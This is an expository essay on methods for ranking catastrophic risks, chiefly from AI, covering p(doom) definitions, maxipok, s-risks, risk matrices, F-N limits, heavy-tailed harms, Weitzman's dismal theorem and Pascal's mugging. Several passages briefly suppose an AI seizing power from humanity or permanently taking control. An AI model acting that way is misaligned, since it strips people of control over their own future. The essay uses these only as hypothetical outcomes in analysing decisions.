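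Ranking by probability alone still depends on magnitude, because somebody has to decide which losses are large enough to count. Suppose risk D has a 10% chance of permanently destroying a fifth of the future's value, and risk E has a 3% chance of destroying all of it. Probability alone puts D first, but E has the larger expected loss, at 3% of the future's value compared with 2% for D.

Maxipok also ranks E first, but only because losing a fifth of the future's value isn't drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe, so D doesn't count. If D's chance rose to 20%, its expected loss would be 4%, more than E's, but D still wouldn't count under maxipok.

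### What "probability of doom" measures

People who work on AI often ask one another for their "probability of doom", or p(doom). The answer is a single percentage, but it depends on what counts as doom and the period it covers.

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) cites three estimates of risk this century from all causes, not only AI. The forecasting site Metaculus gave about 4%, a survey of superforecasters gave 1%, and Toby Ord gave 16%. The first two are for human extinction, while Ord's is for existential catastrophe, which also includes permanent disasters that people survive. Ord may well be more pessimistic than the superforecasters, but the difference between 16% and 1% doesn't show by how much.

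The definitions vary in other ways too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as a catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that people often say "existential risk" when they mean the risk of extinction. Under Bostrom's definition, extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Forethought gives an example of one without extinction, in which a superintelligent AI takes all power from humanity but keeps some people alive, much as people have conserved giant pandas. The forum post *Concepts of existential catastrophe* argues that extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if intelligent life were likely to evolve again.

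Someone with a fixed set of beliefs can therefore give several honest answers. These are one person's invented estimates:

| Outcome by 2100 | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI kills several million people, but humanity recovers | 14% |
| AI permanently takes control, people survive, and the future is nearly worthless | 6% |
| AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value | 3% |
| AI kills everyone, but its own civilization flourishes | 2% |
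| None of these | 75% |

This person's p(doom) is 5% if doom means human extinction, 9% if it means losing nearly all the future's value, and 25% under Chin's definition of catastrophe. Whether the 9% should include the fourth outcome depends on whether a flourishing AI civilization has any value, which is a moral question we can't answer by forecasting.

The end date matters just as much. A person who expects a 0.5% chance of extinction every year should put the probability of extinction at 2% for the four years to the end of 2030 and 31% for the 74 years to the end of 2100. Two people who answer "10%" may disagree widely if one means this decade and the other means this century.

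The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of killing at least a million people and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. For an AI takeover, the chances are 4% and 3%. The pandemic ranks first if the threshold is a million deaths, and the takeover ranks first if it is extinction. Under either threshold, a disaster that kills two million people counts the same as one that kills seven billion.

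### How much futures without a catastrophe differ

Maxipok treats every future without an existential catastrophe as about equally good. Forethought tests this with an imaginary case in which terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable.

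The change in expected value from any action x, compared with doing nothing, is

(P_x − P_0) × K_0 + P_x × (K_x − K_0)

where the subscript 0 stands for doing nothing. The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. For the world government, the first term is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01, and the second is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world government does more harm than good. Maxipok considers only the first term and recommends it. The government would be worth having only if the original risk of extinction were above 5%.

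According to Forethought, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall into two distinct groups, very good and very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously between the two. Forethought calls the first possibility "Dichotomy" and considers three arguments for it.

One argument is that any reasonably good civilization will eventually work out what is best and do it. People also run out of selfish uses for money as they get richer, so even a weak wish to do good might direct most of a very rich society's spending. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments. Others might sincerely spend their fortunes on endless temples to the wrong god. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum version of the essay, argues that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right should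 come to hold more similar moral beliefs if they share all their evidence. But this doesn't apply to people with more specific goals.

Another argument is that value has a ceiling, so many futures come close to the best possible one. This is intuitive, since a world of a hundred billion free, happy people sounds nearly as good as a world can be, and few people would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better. But for the argument to work, the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to approach it and high enough that today's world isn't already close.

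The third argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make futures either enormously valuable or nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this, but points out that different groups may control different parts of space. If one group controls 30% of all resources and uses them in the best way, the future has about 30% of its possible value, which is between the two extremes. A commenter in *Against Maxipok* replies that with a vast number of groups, the differences would average out and most futures would have a similar total value. That seems right if the groups' values are independent, but not if most groups inherit the same values from whoever controls the first settlements.

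In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain why futures in which humanity survives might differ so much in value. A future could go well in most ways and still lose most of its value through one mistake, such as mistreating vast numbers of conscious digital beings. In their simplified model, the value of the future is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, about fourteen times as much. An OK outcome could be either of these. However, the model assumes that a low score on one factor reduces the value of all the others. If the factors were added instead, the scores would be much closer together.

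MacAskill uses a similar product to compare the two problems. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and that if it does, the future would have on average 10% of the value it could have. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, to the expected value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, 36 times as much.

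MacAskill accepts that this argument fails for someone with a very high p(doom). The two gains are equal when the chance of survival equals the fraction of possible value that survivors achieve. With MacAskill's figure of 10% for that fraction, p(doom) would have to exceed 90% for survival to be the larger problem. If the fraction were 70%, a p(doom) above 30% would be enough. Seth Herd, commenting on MacAskill's post, argues that estimates of AI disaster below 10% don't hold up under close examination. Even if Herd is right, the comparison depends at least as much on the fraction of value survivors achieve, and MacAskill's figure for that is much harder to check than a forecast of extinction.

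Some defenders of maxipok think Forethought is criticizing a stronger rule than Bostrom proposed. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt points out that Bostrom called it a rule of thumb at best. A rule of thumb can give the wrong answer about an imaginary world government and still be more useful than the alternatives. Cotton-Barratt also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes that move humanity away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value. If so, these changes would themselves be existential catastrophes, and maxipok would already cover most of what worries Forethought.

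Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. A commenter in *Against Maxipok* expects that the United States, China and Russia could agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. This is a good reason to use a threshold in a treaty. Someone ranking risks privately doesn't need rival governments to agree, so they can count a permanent dictatorship that people survive as a partial loss.

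Another defense of ranking by the probability of catastrophe is that everything else fades with time. Dictatorships and wars end, so perhaps only extinction changes the very long term. Forethought disagrees because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking each copy against the original. It thinks some permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. Forethought adds that if only the end of civilization mattered, preventing an AI takeover would no longer be a priority either, since the AI would carry on a civilization humans started.

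Probability is therefore a reasonable measure for comparing ways AI could end humanity's prospects. It works badly for comparing any of them with a lasting but partial loss, such as AI that helps a government stay in power for centuries.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

The assumption of equal magnitude also fails if some catastrophes are much worse than others. Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) defines "s-risks" as risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all the suffering in Earth's history, and argues that they are worse than extinction risks. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* reports a later definition, which compares the suffering with how much people expect the future to contain anyway.

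Suppose a good future is worth 100 units, extinction is worth zero and a future of mass suffering is worth −1,000. A 3% chance of extinction has an expected loss of 3 units. A 0.5% chance of mass suffering has an expected loss of 0.005 × 1,100, or 5.5 units, so it ranks first even though it is one-sixth as likely. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of extinction to 1% but raise the chance of mass suffering to 1%. The total probability of catastrophe would fall from 3.5% to 2%, so the policy is better under maxipok, but the expected loss would rise from 8.5 units to 12.

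The −1,000 is a moral judgment, and a more negative number would let even a tiny probability dominate the ranking. Forethought argues that the number has no natural limit, because a world of constant agony seems to get many times worse if it gets ten times bigger. A commenter in *Against Maxipok* doubts that the far future would contain many lives not worth living, since people who preferred to die could end their lives, but makes an exception for suffering created deliberately as a threat. However, factory-farmed animals can't choose to end their lives, and digital beings might not be able to either if someone else controlled the computers they ran on.

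In the comments on MacAskill's post, a reader argues that improving the future is more reliably good than prolonging it, because survival could turn out badly. MacAskill largely agrees. Another commenter, Ben West, replies that plans to improve the future are complicated in practice. For example, giving digital beings legal rights might protect them, but they could soon outnumber and disempower humans. West thinks preventing extinction is one of the few goals that seem reliably good.

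### Present harms and speculative ones

Ranking by probability alone puts the harms that AI already causes above any disaster that is merely possible. Kasirzadeh lists many of these harms, including biased decisions, leaks of personal data, disinformation, cyber attacks, mass surveillance and the energy that AI training uses. Each is practically certain to happen at least once this year, so they all rank at the top, but they also tie with one another. That doesn't help a regulator who has to choose between tackling biased hiring and tackling leaked medical records. Counting incidents would break the ties, but it would also rank a million wrong answers to trivia questions above a hundred deaths.

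The question of which harms should come first became a public dispute in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects the objections. Ryan Calo wanted attention to go to privacy, bias and environmental harm, because these are actually happening. Mark Riedl argued that a focus on extinction implies that other harms either aren't happening or don't matter, and warned that attention and research money are limited. Joanna Bryson called existential risk a fantasy and the statement an attempt to interfere with regulation.

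There are reasons to put present harms first besides their high probability. Researchers can count the qualified applicants a biased system has already rejected. Those people have lost something and can ask for a remedy, while the victims of a speculative disaster may never exist. Engineers can also fix the system and check whether the rejections stop. By contrast, an estimated 1% chance of extinction could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and no test this year would reveal the error.

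The main objection to ranking by probability alone is that a more likely risk can do less harm. In the invented register, the faulty medical tool is almost certain to kill people this year, but it has fewer expected deaths over thirty years than either of the less likely risks. Uncertainty about a small probability also isn't a reason to treat it as zero.

A harm that is certain to happen can also be very large, in which case it can rank first without ranking by probability alone. Suppose biased software wrongly denies two million people $1,000 each in benefits every year, for an expected loss of $2 billion a year. A cyberattack with a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The present harm ranks first because of its size, and it would rank second if it affected only half a million people. People who think present harms deserve more attention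 would therefore make a stronger case by measuring those harms than by stressing that they are certain.

Sætra and Danaher want both sides to use ordinary risk management, which handles likely and unlikely dangers together. They sketch a chart with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. They place runaway AI that causes extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They stress that these positions are hypothetical and that a proper analysis might move them. A critic can use the chart to say exactly where the other side is wrong, for example in overestimating the likelihood of runaway AI or underestimating the impact of bias, but the chart doesn't determine which risk comes first.

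Their example of a sensible organization is a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another worries that the business model has no future. A competent board would plan for both. It could also acknowledge a risk but tolerate it for now, so putting extinction on the chart doesn't commit anyone to spending money on it. This only partly answers Riedl's worry, because a risk can take up the board's time before anyone decides to tolerate it.

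Some critics would refuse to draw the chart. Emily Bender has argued that people who warn of extinction are not natural allies of those who work on present harms, and has called their warnings a distraction tactic. Others think that presenting risks as objective quantities is political, because somebody chooses which ones to count. Sætra and Danaher suspect that a shared chart won't win these critics over, though the two camps might still cooperate on audits of algorithms or limits on military AI. They recommend separating the assessment of a risk from the politics of talking about it. Any selfish reasons a company may have to warn about extinction don't make extinction less likely, and a correct warning can still help the company avoid regulation of the harms it causes now.

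Kasirzadeh questions whether the two kinds of harm are separate. The paper describes how smaller harms from AI could gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and public trust, until a modest shock causes a collapse that humanity can't reverse. This differs from the usual picture of existential catastrophe as a sudden, decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. If catastrophe can happen gradually, the magnitude of an everyday harm would include its contribution to the collapse. For example, if disinformation raised the chance of a collapse that killed 100 million people by 0.01 percentage points, it would add 10,000 expected deaths. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how close society is to such a collapse, so we can't yet say how far this would move disinformation up a ranking.

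## What can go wrong when probability is multiplied by magnitude?

Over many independent decisions, ranking risks by probability times magnitude keeps total harm as low as possible. Suppose a health regulator oversees 1,000 hospitals, each with a different AI system, and can fix only one of two faults in each. One fault has a 50% chance of killing one patient, and the other has a 2% chance of killing 100. Fixing the more likely fault everywhere would save about 500 lives on average, while fixing the deadlier one would save about 2,000, because its expected harm is two deaths per hospital rather than half a death. The chance that fixing the deadlier fault would save fewer lives is less than 1 in 10,000.

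If all 1,000 hospitals bought the same AI system, each fault might occur at all of them or at none. Fixing the deadlier fault would then have a 2% chance of saving 100,000 lives and a 98% chance of saving nobody. The average is still 2,000 lives saved, but the regulator decides only once, so good and bad luck can't cancel out. Many AI products run on a few underlying models, so their failures may well be linked in this way.

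Another argument for multiplying probability by magnitude doesn't depend on repetition. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, starts from the idea that a good rule should consider every possible outcome of an act and weight each in proportion to its probability. This leads to expected utility theory, in which people choose the act with the best average outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of rational choice, but lists four challenges to it: unlimited value, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The theory also averages how bad the outcomes are, which need not be proportional to the number of deaths. It supports multiplying probability by deaths only if each death counts the same however many other people die.

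### One number hides the spread

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two engineers who worked on nuclear safety, raise an influential objection to multiplying probability by magnitude. They call "probability times consequence" misleading because it makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent minor accident. They prefer "probability and consequence", and define risk as the whole list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its damage.

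Adding up probability times magnitude across scenarios gives the expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick prefer the whole exceedance curve to this single number. They draw the curve by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities from the most severe downward. They think one curve leaves out too much because the assessor is usually unsure how often each scenario happens, so their fuller definition uses a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. The curves would lie close together if a 5% estimate came from accident records and far apart if it came from a meeting of experts.

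Critics of WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, objected that any list of scenarios is incomplete. As a partial answer, Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a row called "other" for the scenarios nobody has thought of, and estimating its probability as for any other row. The estimate can always use the fact that nothing in that row has happened yet. This is good evidence of a low probability for a type of reactor that has run for forty years, but much weaker evidence for an AI model released last month. Even so, a rough guess is easier to defend than leaving the row out, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

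The definition describes risks much better than it ranks them. In the invented register, risk A is more likely than risk B to kill more than 50 people this year, but less likely to kill more than 1,000. Their curves cross, so the curves alone don't determine which risk ranks first. Somebody has to decide how much more a large accident matters than a small one, and multiplying probability by magnitude is one way to do that.

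People who study risk have not settled on a definition of it. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls that the Society for Risk Analysis once set up a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author explain their own usage.

### Limits that penalize large accidents

Some safety regulators use F-N curves, which show the yearly chance (F) that an installation kills at least a given number of people (N). TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains how a regulator can draw a limit on the same chart. The chance of n or more deaths must not exceed C/n^a, where C sets the height of the line and a sets its steepness. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare, and if a is 2, it has to be a hundred times as rare.

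The Dutch limit for hazardous installations uses 0.001 for C and a slope of 2. Here it is beside a line with the same C and a slope of 1:

| Deaths | Highest yearly chance, slope 1 | Highest yearly chance, Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

According to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, a study of Dutch flood policy, the government first developed the limit for stations selling liquefied petroleum gas, then extended it to other major industrial hazards. The study's reasoning is that many small accidents can go almost unnoticed, while one large accident can shock a whole country.

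A slope of 2 amounts to multiplying probability by the square of the death toll. For this year's risks in the invented register, that gives 9,000 for A, 20 million for B and 1 billion for C. C ranks first, although B has ten times as many expected deaths this year as C. This is the same order that thirty-year expected deaths gave, even though the calculation uses only this year's risks.

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that limits like this one are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. In an invented example, a chemical plant has a yearly chance of 9 in a million of killing 10 people and 9 in 100 million of killing 100. Both are within the Dutch limit. A second plant can have only one kind of accident, with a yearly chance of 11 in 100 million of killing 100 people. The second plant fails, although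 the first has nine times as many expected deaths. The first is also worse if the regulator squares the death tolls before averaging. This happens because the regulator checks each death toll against the limit separately and never adds up the risk from all of them.

Evans and Verlander recommend deciding how bad an accident of each size would be and then minimizing the average badness. This still multiplies, but uses how bad the deaths are instead of how many there are. TU Delft describes another single number, proposed by Dutch flood experts, that accounts for spread by adding three standard deviations to the expected deaths. A 1% chance of one death and a 0.01% chance of 100 deaths both have an expected harm of 0.01 deaths, but they score about 0.3 and 3 on this measure.

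Dutch cost-benefit analyses for flood defenses weigh deaths in proportion to their number, while the industrial limit penalizes large accidents more than proportionally, according to the thesis *How safe is safe enough?*. NIPV's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, a briefing from the Dutch institute for public safety, describes the industrial limit as a guide value, not a hard legal norm. Under the country's newer planning law, zones for fire, explosion and toxic clouds replace the limit, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*.

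A thousand deaths in one accident can be worse than a thousand separate deaths, because a single accident can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a town or bring down a government. An assessor can include those effects in the magnitude. This is clearer than squaring the death toll, because readers can dispute the estimate of each effect instead of the choice of exponent. It also avoids implying that a person's death matters more because others died on the same day.

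### Multiplying ranks instead of quantities

Many risk registers multiply ranks, such as a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2, rather than quantities, and call the answer a risk score. Suppose each step up the likelihood scale means five times the probability, and each step up the impact scale means ten times the harm. A risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5, while a risk with likelihood 3 and impact 2 scores 6, so the second ranks higher. The second is 25 times as likely (5 × 5), but the first is 1,000 times as harmful (10 × 10 × 10), so the first has 40 times the expected harm despite its lower score.

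Ranks show only order, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, compares it to claiming that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35, and points out that safety guidance from the UK's aviation regulator appears to multiply ranks. One AI company multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" to get a score between 1 and 64, and these are probably ranks too.

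The standard critique of these scores concerns the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact with a rating such as "low" or "high" in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can also get the same rating, which Cox calls "range compression". With the fivefold likelihood steps and tenfold impact steps above, likelihood 1 with impact 4 and likelihood 2 with impact 2 both score 4, but the first has 20 times the expected harm. Two risks in the same cell can differ in expected harm by a factor of nearly 50.

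Cox shows that a matrix can do worse than chance when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35. Both are low, so the matrix rates it "low", and the product is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05. One of the two is high, so the matrix rates it "medium", but the product is only 0.035. In this example, every "medium" hazard has a smaller product than every "low" one, so tossing a coin would identify the larger risk more often than using the matrix. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which proposes replacing matrices with quantitative models of cyber attacks, calls such reversals "risk inversion".

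AI risks may well follow this pattern, since chatbots often give slightly wrong answers but none has yet caused a mass-casualty disaster. It is less clear how often matrices mislead in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's claim on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), which is the condition Cox warned about. Even so, every infection that the matrix rated "medium" had a larger product of frequency and severity than every infection it rated "low". Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after generating extra cases from a curve fitted to the data. But the "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk. They advise people to keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to base decisions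 on the ratings alone.

Their data also show a problem that remains when numbers replace ranks. The order depends on the size of the steps between severity levels, which nobody measured. The researchers judged how severe each infection was and converted their judgments into powers of ten, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV. On that scale, Epstein-Barr virus, which was in 90% of donors and which they rated low in severity, has a product of 90, and HIV has a product of 0.1. If each step had meant a factor of 100 instead of ten, HIV would have come first.

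If the size of each step is known, the ranking is easy to correct. Because both scales are logarithmic, the assessor should multiply each rank by the base-10 logarithm of its step and add the results. A fivefold likelihood step has a weight of about 0.7, and a tenfold impact step has a weight of 1. The two risks from the start of this discussion then score 5.7 and 4.1, and the difference of 1.6 corresponds to a factor of about 40 (10^1.6). Printing the quantities on the scale also helps. In two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* found that readers understood uneven scales better when the labels rose in the same proportion as the quantities. It also found that a matrix was not always better than plain text.

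### Averages that depend on rare extremes

Even correct quantities may not have a useful average. For some kinds of harm, the chance of exceeding a given size falls so slowly as the size grows that a handful of extreme events account for nearly all the expected harm. Statisticians describe such harms as heavy-tailed. The usual example is a power law. If an event kills at least L people, the chance that it kills more than x is

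P(X > x) = (L/x)^α

where α (alpha) controls how quickly large events become rare. The average is αL/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because each tenfold increase in size adds at least as much expected harm as the one before.

No event can kill more people than there are, so a real average is always finite. The limit on deaths matters, though. This table shows the average death toll when every event kills at least 1,000 people and any toll above the limit counts as the limit:

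| Highest death toll counted | α = 2 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,990 | 4,700 | 19,000 |
| 10 million | 2,000 | 7,000 | 199,000 |
| 8 billion | 2,000 | 9,000 | 5.7 million |

When α is 2, an assessor can ignore the largest disasters and get nearly the right answer. But when α is 0.5, about 95% of the expected deaths come from events that kill more than 80 million people, and only about 1 event in 280 is that large. A researcher could correctly average the deaths from a hundred events in this distribution and still be wrong about the expected deaths per event by a factor of ten or more.

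Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that ordinary uncertainty about a growth rate can produce a tail like this. Anything that spreads, such as a virus, grows exponentially, so a moderate difference in its growth rate makes an enormous difference to the total. Suppose the final number of victims is e^G, where G is the growth rate multiplied by time, and the chance that G exceeds g is e^(−g/2). Then the chance of more than x victims is e^(−(ln x)/2), or x^(−0.5), which is a power law with α of 0.5. Uncertainty about how fast an AI-written computer worm copies itself could produce the same kind of tail.

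*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) looks for heavy tails in 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. One test divides the deaths in the largest epidemic by the deaths in all of them. If the mean is finite, this ratio should shrink toward zero as the record grows, but it shows no sign of doing so in about 2,500 years of data. The paper's estimate corresponds to an α of about 0.6, which would make the mean infinite if human populations had no limit.

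Cirillo and Taleb allow for the limit by converting the death tolls to a scale with no maximum, fitting the power law there and converting back. This raises the average from 4.9 million to about 7 million. They first developed the method to study war. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies it to 565 conflicts over two thousand years, and the corrected average is at least 1.5 times the recorded average. In both cases, the historical average underestimates the risk because the worst possible event has not happened yet.

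Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed the 72 epidemics and disputed that the data prove a power law. A log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fits about as well. When Corral drew 72 artificial epidemics from a log-normal, they passed the same tests in much the same way. The power law holds only for the 21 epidemics that killed more than about 350,000 people, and its α keeps rising with the cut-off, as it would for a log-normal. Cirillo and Taleb's own estimate is also imprecise, with a finite average little more than one standard error away.

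Even a finite average can depend heavily on impossible death tolls. Corral's fitted curve has an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, and over half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more than eight billion people. Counting those as eight billion lowers the average to about 14 million, which is still twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure. Whichever side is right about the curve's shape, the historical average of 4.9 million is too low.

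The problem is worse for AI because there are no past catastrophes to fit a curve to. We can't tell from a record of biased decisions and leaked data whether α for AI disasters is 2 or 0.5. Any estimate of the expected harm from AI therefore depends mainly on what the assessor assumes about events outside the record.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A lack of data can also create a heavy tail. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts by assuming that future economic growth follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If economists know how wide the curve is, very large losses are so unlikely that they hardly affect the average. But they have to estimate the width from limited data, and averaging over all the widths that fit the data produces a Student's t distribution, whose tails follow a power law.

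The harm from a loss also rises as people get poorer, because an extra dollar matters more to someone with almost nothing. In Weitzman's model, as losses get larger, their probability falls as a power law while the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of a future dollar is infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything now to guarantee a little consumption in the future. Weitzman calls this result the "dismal theorem". More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem.

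Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally, so he puts a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the chance that civilization ends. If they value civilization at 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption; at 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. Other ways of capping the losses have the same drawback. To show that the worry has some basis, Weitzman guesses that gradual climate policies would leave about a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming in the next two centuries or so, an estimate he calls extremely crude.

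Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that heavy tails alone don't make the average loss infinite. In a simplified version, the chance of ending up near consumption level c shrinks like c^k as c approaches zero, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in the Ramsey formula. The average loss is then finite if k + 2 is greater than η. For example, it is finite when k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, but infinite when k is 1 and η is 3.5. Nordhaus also examined past collapses in consumption and found that their tails were not heavy enough to produce the dismal result.

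Nordhaus thinks it is unrealistic to place infinite value on avoiding zero consumption. If we did, the world would have to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20. People don't behave like that, and it is hard to see why they should. Another objection is that Weitzman's theorem doesn't include policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would do the same damage whatever people chose, so they wouldn't affect a comparison between policies.

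Nordhaus also offers a test for whether extreme outcomes make the average unreliable. A city that plans for earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance might ban building within 100 meters of a fault. Planners can then repeat the calculation for chances of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance levels off, the extremes don't matter much. If it keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, the average isn't a safe guide. An assessor of AI risk could likewise raise the highest death toll included in the calculation in steps and see whether the ranking stops changing.

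### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If an assessor counts only the deaths of people now alive, the toll can't exceed about eight billion. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone then comes to 0.008 expected deaths and ranks near the bottom. If the assessor also counts future people who would never be born, the toll has no obvious limit. With 10^20 future lives, the same chance comes to 100 million expected deaths, a hundred times the figure for risk C over thirty years.

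The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Nick Bostrom published a short dialogue about it in 2009. In the dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with far more than it is worth. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until even a tiny chance that he will keep his word makes the expected gain larger than the value of the wallet. If value has no upper limit and Pascal's doubt doesn't grow as fast as the promise, Pascal should hand over his wallet. If the mugger threatened a catastrophe instead of promising a reward, the same arithmetic would apply, and anyone could move a risk to the top of a risk register by describing a large enough disaster.

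The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts a conclusion of this kind in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). "Fanaticism" here means that for any sure benefit and any nonzero probability, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Suppose you could certainly save one life. A 99% chance of saving a million seems better. Reducing the probability by 1% of its current value and multiplying the lives by a million again seems better still. After about 2,060 such steps, the chance of saving anybody is one in a billion. If each step is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the final gamble is better than saving one person for certain. Anyone who disagrees has to say which step isn't an improvement, or deny that "better than" carries over.

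In *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) prove a related result about losses. If a chance of a small gain can make up for a risk of a small loss, then a few other mild assumptions imply that a chance of a small gain can also make up for a risk of a huge loss. They think it is harder to decide what to conclude from this.

Putting a ceiling on value blocks the mugging, but Wilkinson discusses an odd consequence. Each extra good life adds less value when the world has already contained many good lives. How much to pay to prevent a disaster could then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, and a regulator would find that hard to explain.

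The problem doesn't apply to every estimate of AI catastrophe. AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10% are not tiny, and people take precautions against much less likely dangers, such as house fires. Someone who thinks those estimates are far too high should argue that they are wrong, since multiplying a 5% chance by a large loss is not like paying the mugger. The comparison fits better when the estimated probability is one in a trillion and matters only because of the size of the future.

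### Ignoring or reweighting small probabilities

Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, a philosophy paper from 2019, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The French naturalist Buffon made a similar proposal in the eighteenth century. He suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Under such a rule, Pascal could refuse to give his wallet to a mugger who promises him an enormous reward, and assessors could disregard claims supported only by the size of the possible disaster.

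What a probability cut-off excludes depends on how the assessor divides up the risks. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, spread evenly over 2,000 separate routes. Each route has a 1 in 200,000 chance, so Buffon's rule would exclude them all. If the assessor lists them as a single risk, it counts in full, with 80 million expected deaths. An assessor could apply the cut-off only to the total, but would then have to decide which risks belong together.

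Buffon's cut-off also causes trouble when a small risk is repeated. The invented chatbot's one-in-a-million chance of serious harm per conversation is far below the cut-off, but it adds up to a 63% chance each day. The cut-off therefore has to apply to the company's whole decision to release the chatbot, and perhaps to all similar decisions by all companies. The rule also treats two systems as equal if their only difference is that one has an extra one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. Nobody would choose the more dangerous system, so the rule needs an exception for ties.

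Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, is a gentler alternative. It begins with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of that chance. For a single harm of size m with probability p, the weighted harm is

m × (1 − (1 − p)²) = p × m × (2 − p)

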